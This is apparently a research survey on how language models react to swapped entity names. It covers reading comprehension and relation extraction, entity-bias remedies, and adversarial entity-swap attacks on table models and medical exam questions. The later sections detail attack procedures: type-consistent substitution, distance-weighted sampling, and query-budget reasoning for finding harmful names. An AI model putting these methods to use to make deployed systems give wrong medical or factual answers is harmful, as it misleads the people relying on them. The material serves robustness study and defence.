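In extractive reading comprehension, a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. If the answer is "Michael" and he is renamed throughout the passage and question, the model should select the new name. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tested this with the names of people, organizations and places. They drew the new names from the answers to other test questions, from public lists of real names, and from random strings of letters such as "Uqlcs". For each source, they made five altered test sets and averaged the results.

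The table gives the percentage of answers that BERT got exactly right:

| Dataset | Original | Other answers' names | Names from public lists | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

Human annotators marked the answers in the first three datasets. The creators of SearchQA and TriviaQA automatically matched questions with passages that contained the answer, whether or not the passage explained why it was correct. Yan and colleagues suggest that these passages taught the models to rely on background knowledge about names. For example, a model might choose "Jack Higgins" whenever a question asks for an author and his name appears in the passage.

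Part of the drop on SearchQA and TriviaQA may come from questions that the name swaps made unanswerable. If a passage never says that Jack Higgins is an author, a reader has to know it already, and once his name is changed, the question can't be answered from the passage. Yan and colleagues manually checked whether their software found and replaced the names correctly, but that check does not show whether the questions could still be answered.

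Comparing the three sources of names helps to separate two causes of the drop in performance. Names from other answers are familiar to the model, so Yan and colleagues attribute most of the drop with these names to the model no longer being able to use what it knows about the original entity. They attribute the further drops with the other two sources to names that look less and less like those in the training data. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14 points with names from other answers, another 9 with names from public lists, and another 25 with random strings.

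Swapping place names lowered accuracy the most. With names from public lists, BERT's accuracy on TriviaQA questions about places fell from 76.4% to 40.1%. On the two automatically built datasets, scores were 8 to 10 points lower with romanized Chinese names for people than with American ones.

The large versions of the models lost about as much accuracy on TriviaQA as the smaller ones. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced entity names in SQuAD with African names and got a different result. In their tests of three models, the large versions did comparatively well, and people's names were especially difficult. The two studies used different datasets and names, so it remains unclear whether size helps in general.

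Balasubramanian and colleagues found that SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict whole phrases instead of single word pieces, was hardly more stable than BERT on paraphrases and coreference. Yan and colleagues later found it much more robust on TriviaQA. With random strings as names, SpanBERT scored 51.9% and BERT scored 25.4%. Most of SpanBERT's advantage came from unfamiliar names.

### When the correct answer changes too

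A swap can also change the correct answer, and the model should then change its answer too. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another entity so that the passage contradicted what the model had learned. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany", even though the altered passage said that the country had declared war on Taiwan.

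They tested T5, a Google model that writes its answers freely, after fine-tuning it on Natural Questions. Counting only questions that it had answered correctly before the swap, they defined a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model gives the original answer to 20% of questions, the substitute to 50% and something else to 30%, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, although the model follows the passage on only half the questions.

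The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. It also rose with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it went from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. The larger models had presumably memorized more answers and were therefore more likely to give a memorized answer instead of the one in the passage.

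Longpre and colleagues also trained T5 with passages of varying relevance and found that the less often the passages contained the answer, the more the model later relied on memory. This supports Yan and colleagues' explanation for SearchQA and TriviaQA. It is stronger evidence than the original comparison because Longpre and colleagues varied the passages directly, while Yan and colleagues compared existing datasets that differ in many ways.

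Some wrong answers did not come from memory. A version of RoBERTa limited to selecting words from the passage had a negligible memorization ratio but still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Some altered passages also made little sense, such as one in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". Human readers identified the intended answer in 82% of the altered examples they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

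As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and accepted either name. The model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. However, in a sample of 40 of these answers, 40% were forms of the original answer that the strict scoring had rejected. This leaves about 9% of cases in which the change of name led to a different answer.

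Adding altered passages to the training data almost eliminated the reliance on memory, cutting the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so learning to follow the passage also helped when the model had no memorized answer to use.

According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), a 2022 study extended the method to several passages at once and found that models often answered with an entity from the passages even after changes to the text had removed the support for that answer. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) used the same kind of swap on large language models to test a way of making them follow the passage.

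### What a random sample of names can show

When harmful names are common, random draws easily reveal that a model is sensitive to names. They also give a fair estimate of how it handles a typical new name, but they reveal much less about the worst name on the list.

Suppose an attacker tries 50 random names from a list on one input and none works. If a share p of the list is harmful, the chance of missing every harmful name is (1 − p)^50, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 5.8%. The attacker can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of the names are harmful. On the list of 2,300 drugs from the 2024 attacks, up to about 130 names could still be harmful. The upper limit on the harmful share is 26% after ten failed attempts and 45% after five.

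The most reassuring result of the period has the same problem, because it came from a test that tried too few names to rule out rare harmful ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues also changed the names of people in SQuAD questions, trying ten names for each question. BERT's F-score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9, and they called the task "completely robust". Suppose, though, that one name in 10,000 is harmful for every question. Ten random tries would find it for about one question in 1,000, which would lower the score by roughly the 0.1 points they observed. An attacker who tried all 10,000 names would make the model fail on every question.

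A tagger's score on an individual name can also be far below its average for the group. The older tagger tested by Agarwal and colleagues had an average F-score of 84.2 with Vietnamese names, but 37.9 with one of them, "My On". It scored 37.8 with "Trinity Washington", from a set of deliberately difficult American names. Both names contain words that could easily be something other than a person's name.

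Agarwal and colleagues put the same name into every sentence, so these scores show that one name can defeat a tagger across much of a test set. An attacker who found such a name could reuse it without searching again. Balasubramanian and colleagues searched about 5,000 first names for ones that would have a similar effect on grammar correction. The ten most harmful lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points on the training data and 0.1 to 0.2 points on new sentences, so an attacker would have to search for a new name for each sentence in that task.

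## From 2022: Entity bias as a causal account, and the remedies built on it

By 2021, renaming tests had shown that models rely on names, and some results suggested that memorized answers were the cause. From 2022, researchers developed a more general explanation, entity bias. Training texts link certain names with certain outcomes, and the model uses that link instead of the input text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines entity bias as predictions that change solely because of the entity's identity, when the sentence contains enough evidence to determine the answer regardless of the name.

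Much of this work concerns relation extraction, in which a model decides how two entities in a sentence are related. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked it to choose between "founder" and "visitor". It chose "founder", although the sentence describes a visit.

### Names in a causal graph

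In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) drew the explanation as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The text (X) determines which entities appear (E), and both X and E affect the predicted relation (Y). The arrow from E to Y is the shortcut, because through it the names can influence the prediction regardless of the rest of the sentence.

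To measure the shortcut, they hid every word except the two names and ran a RoBERTa-based model again. The model repeated its prediction in more than half of the sentences where it had originally predicted a job title, an employer or a person's origin. Some of this reliance on names is reasonable, since a person paired with "chairman" probably holds that title, whoever the person is. The test therefore does not separate reliance on an entity's type, which a careful reader would also use, from reliance on its identity.

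Wang, Mo and colleagues point out that the arrow between X and E could also run the other way, if a writer starts with an entity in mind. Observed data cannot settle the direction, because both graphs describe the same joint probability:

P(X) P(E|X) P(Y|X,E) = P(E) P(X|E) P(Y|X,E)

In their analysis, the following adjustment removes the influence of the particular entity:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E)

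Here do(X) means setting the text deliberately instead of observing it. The right-hand side averages the predictions over all possible entities, weighting each by how common it is overall. No one can run a large model on every possible name, so practical methods have to approximate this correction.

### Subtracting the prediction from the names

The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, called CoRE, compares the model's scores for the full sentence with its scores when some of the input is hidden:

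Y_final = Y_x − λ₁ Y_names − λ₂ Y_blank

Y_x holds the scores for the full sentence, Y_names the scores with only the two names visible, and Y_blank the scores with everything hidden. The last term corrects for a general preference for some relations over others. A search over values from −2 to 2 sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to the pair that works best on validation data.

Suppose a sentence says that Maria works at Duke University, but the model associates universities with students. With invented scores, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2, the correction works as follows:

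| Relation | Full sentence | Names only | Blank | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the school | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.96 |
| Works there | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.14 |
| No relation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The prediction changes from "attended the school" to "works there". If λ₁ were below 0.35, the correction would be too weak to change it.

CoRE requires no retraining, but it needs the model's scores and an extra run for each sentence. The researchers tested it on four relation datasets, using an F-score that counts rare and common relations equally. CoRE added 1.4 to 2.9 points to LUKE, a model pretrained to represent entities as well as words, and 0.9 to 1.3 points to the RoBERTa-based model. On TACRED, a large relation dataset, LUKE rose from 58.8 to 61.7. Removing the names-only term lowered that score to 59.5, so the term contributed 2.2 of the 2.9 points.

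Gains were much larger on a harder test, where LUKE rose from 51.9 to 69.3 on TACRED. This test included only sentences whose names alone suggested the wrong relation. Subtracting the names-only scores nearly always helps there, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text. On the full test set, the correction also applies to sentences whose names suggest the right relation, and the gain is only a few points.

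The subtraction also failed to help when Wang, Mo and colleagues applied it to a version of TACRED with replaced entities. Their RoBERTa model's score fell from 62.3 to 61.2, which they attribute partly to choosing the weights on data with a different mix of entities.

### Blending a name with its neighbours

Wang, Mo and colleagues instead changed the entity's representation before the rest of the model processed it. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a name, their method finds the three nearest tokens in the model's embedding space. It forms the smallest convex region that contains the four tokens' vectors (in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them). The method replaces the token's vector with a random point in this region during training, and with the region's centre when the trained model makes a prediction.

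The idea is that neighbours share useful general information but not the misleading details. A blend of Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos still represents a person but is less closely tied to the founding of Microsoft. Too few neighbours leave the original association in place, and too many blur the useful information.

The table shows their results for relation extraction with RoBERTa, given as F-scores, and for TriviaQA reading comprehension with SpanBERT, given as percentages of exact answers.

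| Method | Relations, original | Relations, new names | Reading, original | Reading, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masked names | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Training on swapped names | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Neighbour blend | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

The blend did best on new names in both tasks. In the reading task, though, the training data already contained swapped answers. Training on swaps alone raised the score on new names by 7.7 points, and the blend added only 1.4 more.

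Marking each entity's type in the input is much simpler and worked about as well for relations. With type labels, the uncorrected model scored 68.9 on new names, slightly above the 68.0 of the blend without them. Using both added another 2.9 points. Part of the original weakness therefore came from a lack of information about what kind of thing an unfamiliar name referred to.

Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, repeated the comparison on general, financial and biomedical text. They added a method that learns a mean and a spread for each name's vector, draws a random vector from that range, and mixes it equally with the original. A penalty during training limits how much specific information the random vector can carry. For RoBERTa-large, the F-scores with original and new names were:

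| Method | General (TACRED) | Financial (REFinD) | Biomedical (BioRED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.8 / 61.5 | 75.1 / 72.7 | 57.7 / 47.9 |
| Masked names | 62.0 / 60.6 | 70.4 / 71.2 | 55.2 / 45.7 |
| Training on swapped names | 67.1 / 61.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 | 56.9 / 46.8 |
| Neighbour blend | 70.5 / 67.5 | 74.9 / 73.7 | 57.3 / 52.5 |
| Learned random vector | 70.7 / 67.2 | 75.4 / 74.4 | 63.0 / 52.5 |

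The neighbour blend remained effective, and the newer method beat it on new names only on the financial data, by less than a point. Both methods recovered most of the loss on TACRED but only about half of it on BioRED.

### Placeholders for closed models

Users of a commercial model usually cannot change its embeddings, so Wang, Mo and colleagues applied the same idea in the prompt. Their method replaces each name with a placeholder and asks the model for two similar entities. It then adds a description such as "Assume subject_entity can be any of", followed by the original name and the two new ones in random order. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor" in the Microsoft example.

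They tested GPT-3.5 on texts that contradicted what it had learned. Without special task instructions, the method raised the rate of exact answers in reading comprehension by 20.5 points over the best alternative prompt. In relation extraction, it lowered the memorization ratio, the measure introduced by Longpre and colleagues, by 17.6 points. All the test texts paired names with misleading contexts, so the results do not show whether the method harms answers to ordinary questions.

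Hiding the names without the description removed the bias, but it also removed information the model needed. The memorization ratio fell to zero, and the relation F-score dropped from 71.8 to 37.9.

### Frequency and number of tokens

Models often represent a common name as one token and split a rarer one into several. For example, "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". If a model handles the two names differently, the cause could be how often the model saw each name in training, how many tokens each has, or the social group associated with each.

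An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of a first name's token count from the effects of the race and gender associated with it. They used multiple-choice questions about social situations in which the correct answer does not depend on the person's name. For 686 first names, they recorded how often BERT chose distractors containing particular words. When the question named "Nichelle", BERT chose distractors containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases, about 3.4%. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of these rates for each name.

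They then compared groups of names that differed in only one of the three factors. A simple classifier could usually use the profiles to tell the groups apart with nearly 100% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. So the number of tokens is related to BERT's behaviour even among names associated with the same race and gender, but the differences may be small despite the high accuracy. The comparison also did not hold frequency fixed.

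Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, controlled for frequency directly. They made 200 pairs of first names, matching the two names in each pair on associated race and gender, length, and frequency in Florida's voter records. One name in each pair was a single token in all three of their main models, and the other had two or three tokens. They measured the probabilities that a middle layer of each model assigned to adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" in four settings, including hiring and lending.

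Single-token names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards the adjectives that fitted each task, such as favourable ones in hiring. Most of the effect came from Qwen3-4B. The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and mixed in Ministral-3-3B. By the models' final layer, the difference had reversed in two of the four settings, so single-token names had no consistent advantage in the output. The researchers also could not observe the training data, where a name's frequency may differ from its frequency in voter records.

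Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found an effect of popularity but none of token count. They asked five small open models which of two first names fitted a sentence better, and each model tended to prefer the name that was more common in US birth records. Token count made no visible difference in a plot, so they left it out of their statistical model and therefore did not test popularity with token count held fixed. Together, the three studies give reasonable evidence that both properties matter in some models, but they do not establish which matters more.

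### Training on swapped examples

If the bias comes from links in the training data, swapping names in that data should weaken those links. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated reliance on memorized answers this way. Later tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues also found clear gains on new names, but scores fell by 2.7 points on the original reading questions and 4.5 points on the original relation data.

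The 2025 tests were less favourable. Mensah and colleagues found that training on swaps lowered RoBERTa's scores on all three datasets, with both new and original names. The results may differ between tasks because swapped answers in reading comprehension teach the model to copy from the passage, while random swaps in relation extraction remove useful information about the entities.

An and Rudinger also reported little success after training BERT on 16 times as much data, with names balanced across groups. The classifier could still separate the groups, and they concluded that much of the bias came from pretraining. But their measure could miss an improvement. If training made every difference ten times smaller but left the pattern intact, the classifier might still separate the groups perfectly.

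Training on altered text need not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) trained medical and scientific versions of BERT and RoBERTa on a mixture of original and attacked texts. Performance improved by an average of 11.3 points on attacked texts and 2.4 points on unaltered ones. Their attacks used misspellings and word substitutions, so the gains may not carry over to swapped drug or disease names.

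### Masking and anonymizing names

Replacing every name with a placeholder offers stronger protection in principle. If two versions of a text become identical after masking, swapping the name cannot change the model's answer. But the model also loses the information in the name. In the 2025 tests, masking lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points on the original TACRED data and gave no benefit on new names.

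Hiding names only during extra pretraining avoids most of this drawback. Yan and colleagues masked entities in ordinary text and trained models to recover them, then fine-tuned the models as usual. On TriviaQA, this raised SpanBERT's accuracy with new names from 63.1% to 65.9%, with no loss on the original questions. Training on swapped answers gave a much larger gain.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured the cost of masking for five older chat models on eleven benchmarks. They replaced entities with numbered labels that showed their type, such as LOC-1 for a place. The effect depended on what the names contributed to the task:

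- On stories that require several steps of reasoning, no model lost more than 3 points. Numbered labels are enough to tell the characters apart. When the researchers used the same marker for every entity, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 73% to 52%.
- On questions that the model had to answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80% to 32%.
- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models improved by 1 to 8 points. The researchers suggest that the original names had triggered false associations.
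- On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, scores fell by 3 to 7 points.

The MedQA figures need caution because, in one example, the model chose A when the key was C and still received full marks. The software had hidden three of the four answer options in that question. This example also shows that masking suits exam questions poorly, since a model can't judge an option that no longer names anything. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymized did not help.

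Masking also depends on a tagger, the software that finds the names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining a model on text anonymized with a tagger that missed 10–13% of entity mentions, and the missed names were more likely to be rare. These misses matter little when the aim is to limit what a model memorizes, but an attacker could choose a rare name that the tagger overlooks.

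### Standard names and averaged predictions

A program can also replace synonyms with one standard name before the model reads the text. If it changes "Tylenol" to "acetaminophen", both versions of a question become identical. The drops that Gallifant and colleagues found after such swaps roughly indicate how much this could recover, although they don't measure the remedy itself. The program needs a complete and accurate list of synonyms, and the model may know the standard name less well than the brand name. Standardizing names doesn't protect against a distractor swap that introduces a different drug.

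Averaging comes closest to the causal formula. The defender replaces the name with several others, runs the model on each version and combines the predictions. Suppose one name in ten misleads the model on a particular input. A majority vote over five random replacements, excluding the original name, fails only when at least three mislead the model, which happens about 0.9% of the time. If four names in ten are misleading, the vote fails about 32% of the time.

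Each prediction then takes five calls instead of one. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the same idea with two calls in their defence, which improved their worst-case coreference score. The neighbour blend runs the model only once because it averages the embeddings, but it requires access to the model's internals. Averaging over random names also works only if the correct answer stays the same when the name changes. A defender can rename a person in a news story, but replacing the drug in an exam option would change the option.

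## 2023-2024: Choosing replacement entities by distance in embedding space

From 2019 to 2022, researchers mostly chose replacement names at random. When harmful names are rare, random choice wastes most of an attacker's queries, so an attacker limited to a few queries needs a way to decide which names to try first. From 2023, researchers based that decision on distances in a text embedding space, which an attacker can calculate without querying the target model.

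### Tables filled with unfamiliar names

In *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap*, Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp attacked a model that labels the columns of a table by type. A column can have several correct labels. For example, a column that lists Rafael Nadal and other players can be labeled both "athlete" and "person".

Overlap between the usual training and test data motivated the attack. In WikiTables, a standard dataset for this task, 61.0% of the people, 71.9% of the organizations and 80.9% of the sports teams appeared in both the training and the test tables. For 15 types, the overlap was 100%. A model could therefore score well by memorizing each name's type, and the test would not show how it handled new names.

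The attack on a column has four steps:

1. It hides each entity in turn and records how far the model's scores for the correct types fall. The largest fall is the entity's importance.
2. It selects a fixed share of the entities, starting with the most important.
3. For each selected entity, it collects the other entities of the same specific type and represents them all as vectors.
4. It substitutes the entity whose vector is least similar to the original's.

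The text twice describes the last step as choosing the "most dissimilar" entity, but the printed formula picks the most similar one, so the formula is probably a mistake.

Koleva and colleagues tested the attack on TURL, a language model for tables, in a version that reads only the entities:

| Entities swapped | F-score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 83.4 | 90.3 | 77.8 |
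| 40% | 72.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 |
| 60% | 55.3 | 80.4 | 42.1 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 67.7 | 28.4 |
| 100% | 26.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 |

Replacing every entity lowered the F-score by 62 points, or 70% of its original value. Distance from the originals was only part of the cause, because the replacements in this test were also new to the model. They came from a filtered list that excluded every entity in the training data.

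The comparison with random replacements isolates the effect of distance better. Koleva and colleagues drew random names from the filtered list and from the full test set, and the distance rule lowered the score more than either. Replacing the most important entities instead of random ones added only about 3 points to the drop. It can't have contributed to the 70% figure, because that figure comes from replacing every entity.

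The attack is soft-label because it needs the model's scores. It uses its queries to find the important entities. For a column of 20 entities, this takes 21 queries before the attack changes anything. Choosing replacements takes no queries, but the attack tries only one replacement for each entity.

Other attacks had already used distance or similarity in a more limited way. AddSent attacks reading comprehension models by adding a misleading sentence to a passage. Siro and Ajayi describe it as swapping names and numbers in the question for their nearest neighbours in GloVe, an embedding of single words. Dirkson and colleagues used similarity only to filter random candidates and to choose among the successful ones.

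### What counts as an adversarial distractor

Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied distance-based selection to medical exam questions in *Zero-shot sampling of adversarial entities in biomedical question answering*. "Zero-shot" means the prompt gives the model no worked examples. Xian and colleagues later published an expanded version as *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*.

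They write a multiple-choice question as

Q = (C, S, D, k)

where C is the context (such as a patient's history), S is the question itself, D is the set of distractors and k is the key. The attack removes one distractor, d, and adds a replacement, d′:

D′ = (D without d) ∪ {d′}

The replacement is adversarial if the model's most probable answer is the correct answer, k, for the original question but a different answer for the altered question. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts. A targeted version would require the model to choose a particular distractor.

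The definition also limits the edit distance between the two questions, which is the number of small text edits needed to turn one into the other. This limit is separate from the query budget and does little to preserve meaning.

Many options contain more than one name, and Xian and colleagues extend the definition to cover them. One of their questions describes a man with chest pain on exertion, and the correct answer is "Metoprolol and a statin daily. Sublingual nitroglycerin as needed." A distractor combines metoprolol with ranolazine. The attack replaces metoprolol in that distractor with N-acetylglucosamine, a sugar compound, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then switches from the correct answer to a third option, which the attack did not change. This counts as a success, although the new name made the altered option less plausible.

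### The substitution procedure

The attack template, type-consistent entity substitution (TCES), works as follows:

1. Ask the model the original question, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Run a tagger to find the named entities and their types. Xian and colleagues used scispaCy, a program for biomedical text.
3. Keep the entities in the distractors that have the chosen type, either drug or disease.
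4. Measure each one's distance from the key, and select the nearest for replacement.
5. Draw a candidate from the list for that type, after removing the key from the list.
6. Put the candidate in place of the selected entity, and query the model.
7. If the answer is wrong, stop and return the candidate. Otherwise, remove it from the list and go back to step 5, until the query budget runs out.

The first version of the attack drew only one replacement entity, so it needed at most two queries per question, including the query for the original question. For consistency, Xian and colleagues selected the distractor entity nearest the key, and they report that the effects they found do not depend on that choice.

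For example, in one of their questions, a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has burning on urination, and the options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin. The best answer is nitrofurantoin. If ampicillin is the distractor nearest to it, the attack tries one drug after another in ampicillin's place and leaves the other options unchanged.

A second correct answer could still remain after removing nitrofurantoin from the list, because doctors also use fosfomycin for urinary infections in pregnancy. A model that chose fosfomycin would not have made a clear mistake.

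The candidate lists came from the 2023 versions of two public databases. The more than 2,300 drugs are products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and listed in DrugCentral, an online drug reference. The more than 9,800 diseases come from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which records links between chemicals, genes and diseases. Specialists maintain both databases, so the names are real, but some of the diseases are very rare.

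A replacement of the same type may still not fit the question. One question asks which test would confirm osteomalacia, a softening of the bones, and the attack replaces "dietary vitamin D2" with "stiripentol". Both belong to the broad group "Chemicals & Drugs", but stiripentol treats seizures, and measuring it would reveal nothing about the patient's bones. A careful reader would find this option easier to reject than the original.

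In step 5 of TCES, an attacker can choose a candidate by drawing uniformly at random, weighting the draw by distance, going through the list in order of distance, or using an estimated gradient. Because the other steps stay the same, a difference in success between these methods comes from the choice of candidates. Comparisons of synonym attacks before 2020 often did not keep the other steps the same.

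### Weighting the draw by distance

Powerscaled distance-weighted sampling (PDWS) gives each candidate a probability that depends on its distance from the key. If h_j is the distance of candidate j, its probability is

p_j = h_j^n ÷ Σ_i h_i^n

where the sum runs over all the candidates on the list. Xian and colleagues use cosine distance. The exponent n can be any real number. A positive n favours distant names, a negative n favours close ones, and n = 0 gives every name the same probability.

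Suppose four names are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With n = −2, their weights are 1 ÷ 0.1² = 100, then 25, 6.25 and about 1.56, for a total of about 132.8. Dividing each weight by this total gives probabilities of about 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%. With n = 2, the same four probabilities are in reverse order.

The effective number of candidates, 1 ÷ Σ p_j², is one measure of how concentrated the draw is. It equals the length of the list when all names are equally likely, and 1 when a single name is certain to be drawn.

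| n | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.8 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 1.1 |
| −2 | 75.3% | 18.8% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| −1 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.3% | 1.7 |

Moving n away from zero focuses the search but reduces its coverage. The attack still tests as many different names as its budget allows, because it removes each failed candidate. But those names increasingly come from one part of the embedding space, and repeated attacks on the same question test mostly the same names. This is why Xian and colleagues describe the method's coverage as controllable.

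Weighting the draws by distance helps only if the names that fool the model are at the distances the exponent favors. Suppose that only the name at distance 0.1 fools the model and the attacker has two queries. The chance of testing that name is 97% with n = −2, 50% with uniform random draws, and 5% with n = 2. A badly chosen exponent can therefore be much worse than drawing names uniformly.

### Why the exponents are so large

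In practice, sampling with n = 2 or n = −2 would hardly differ from random sampling. Xian and colleagues searched for the best exponent between −50 and 50, and found that going beyond this range made little difference to the models' accuracy. An attacker may need such large values because of two properties of long lists in embedding space.

PDWS depends only on the ratios between distances, which are often close to 1. In an embedding with 768 dimensions, a common size, about 95% of randomly chosen directions lie at a cosine distance between 0.93 and 1.07 from any given vector. A name at the upper end of this range is only 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as one at the lower end when n = 2, but about 1,100 times as likely when n = 50. Drug names are not randomly distributed, since related drugs cluster together, but most of the list may still lie at similar distances from any one key.

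The length of the list matters too, because thousands of small weights can outweigh a single large one. Suppose one drug is at distance 0.25 from the key and the other 2,299 are at 0.5. The close drug's weight is then 2^(−n) times that of any other:

| n | Probability of drawing the close drug | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2,300 |
| −2 | 0.17% | 2,291 |
| −10 | 31% | 10.5 |
| −20 | 99.8% | 1.0 |

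With n = −2, the attack is four times as likely to pick the close drug as any other, but it will almost certainly not pick it. By n = −20, the attack nearly always picks the close drug on the first draw.

Negative exponents are also very sensitive to near-duplicates of the key. A spelling variant at distance 0.01 is 50 times closer than a name at 0.5, so with n = −10 its weight is about 10^17 times larger. If the list contains such a variant, the attack will try it first. If a variant has the same vector as the key, its distance is zero and the formula divides by zero.

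The query budget per question excludes the queries used to find a good exponent n. An attacker who tries eleven values of n on 1,000 questions, with one swap each, makes 11,000 queries to tune the attack. This adds few queries per question if the chosen value works on many later questions, but an attacker interested in a single question gains nothing from the search.

### The limits, and going through the list in order

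As n grows towards positive infinity, the farthest name's probability approaches 1. Xian and colleagues prove this by dividing every weight by the largest, h_max^n. The farthest name then has weight 1, and every other name has weight (h_j ÷ h_max)^n, which shrinks towards zero because the ratio is below 1. If two names tie for the greatest distance, they share the probability equally.

In the opposite limit, as n approaches negative infinity, the probability of drawing the listed name nearest to the key approaches 1, as long as its distance from the key is above zero and no other name is equally close. The paper's account, in which the draw would always pick the key itself and the limit is "not attained" because the key is not on the list, is misleading because the same argument applies to the nearest remaining name.

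These limits suggest deterministic attacks. B-nearest sampling tests names from nearest to farthest until one succeeds or it has made B queries. B-farthest sampling does the same in reverse order. On the four-name list with a budget of two, B-nearest tests the names at distances 0.1 and 0.2, and B-farthest tests those at 0.8 and 0.4.

Neither method has an exponent to tune, and both depend only on the order of the distances. Their drawback is that the search region is fixed. On the drug list, eight queries of B-nearest sampling always test the same eight drugs for a given key, so if all eight are harmless, running the attack again cannot help. Xian and colleagues make this point in favour of PDWS, whose exponent lets the attacker move between regions. An attacker could get some of the same flexibility without an exponent, for example by testing the four nearest and the four farthest names.

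Weighting samples by distance came from computer vision. *Sampling matters in deep embedding learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for contrastive learning, which trains an embedding by comparing examples with one another. According to Xian and colleagues, that version used Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and its weights depended on the number of dimensions in the embedding. PDWS replaces this dependence with the adjustable exponent. The attacker uses the embedding only to choose names, without changing it.

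### DiscreteZOO with names in place of words

Xian and colleagues compared PDWS with an adapted version of DiscreteZOO, the gradient-estimating attack by Berger and colleagues. The adapted version does not rank words first, because TCES has already selected the position. Each point in the embedding now represents a whole name, which may be several words long.

The update itself is much the same, but e₀ is now the vector of the distractor entity to be replaced, and the M samples are names. After a step of size λ along the estimated gradient g, the attack takes the nearest name on the list:

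d′ = the name e_j with the smallest distance h(e₀ + λg, e_j)

Written this way, DiscreteZOO's step uses the same nearest-name rule as B-nearest sampling but measures distance from a different point, or anchor. B-nearest sampling and PDWS always measure distance from the key, while DiscreteZOO measures it from a point that starts at the original distractor and moves in response to query results.

Changing the anchor from the key to the original distractor can reverse the order of the candidates. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, the key might point at 0°, the original distractor at 60°, and two candidates at 10° and 70°. The candidates' cosine distances are then 0.02 and 0.66 from the key, and 0.36 and 0.02 from the distractor. An attack that prefers close names would try the 10° candidate first if it measures from the key, and the 70° candidate first if it measures from the distractor.

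For exam questions, it makes sense to measure distance from the correct answer, because the model has to distinguish that answer from each distractor. Koleva and colleagues had to measure from the entity they replaced, because the correct answer in their task is a type rather than another name.

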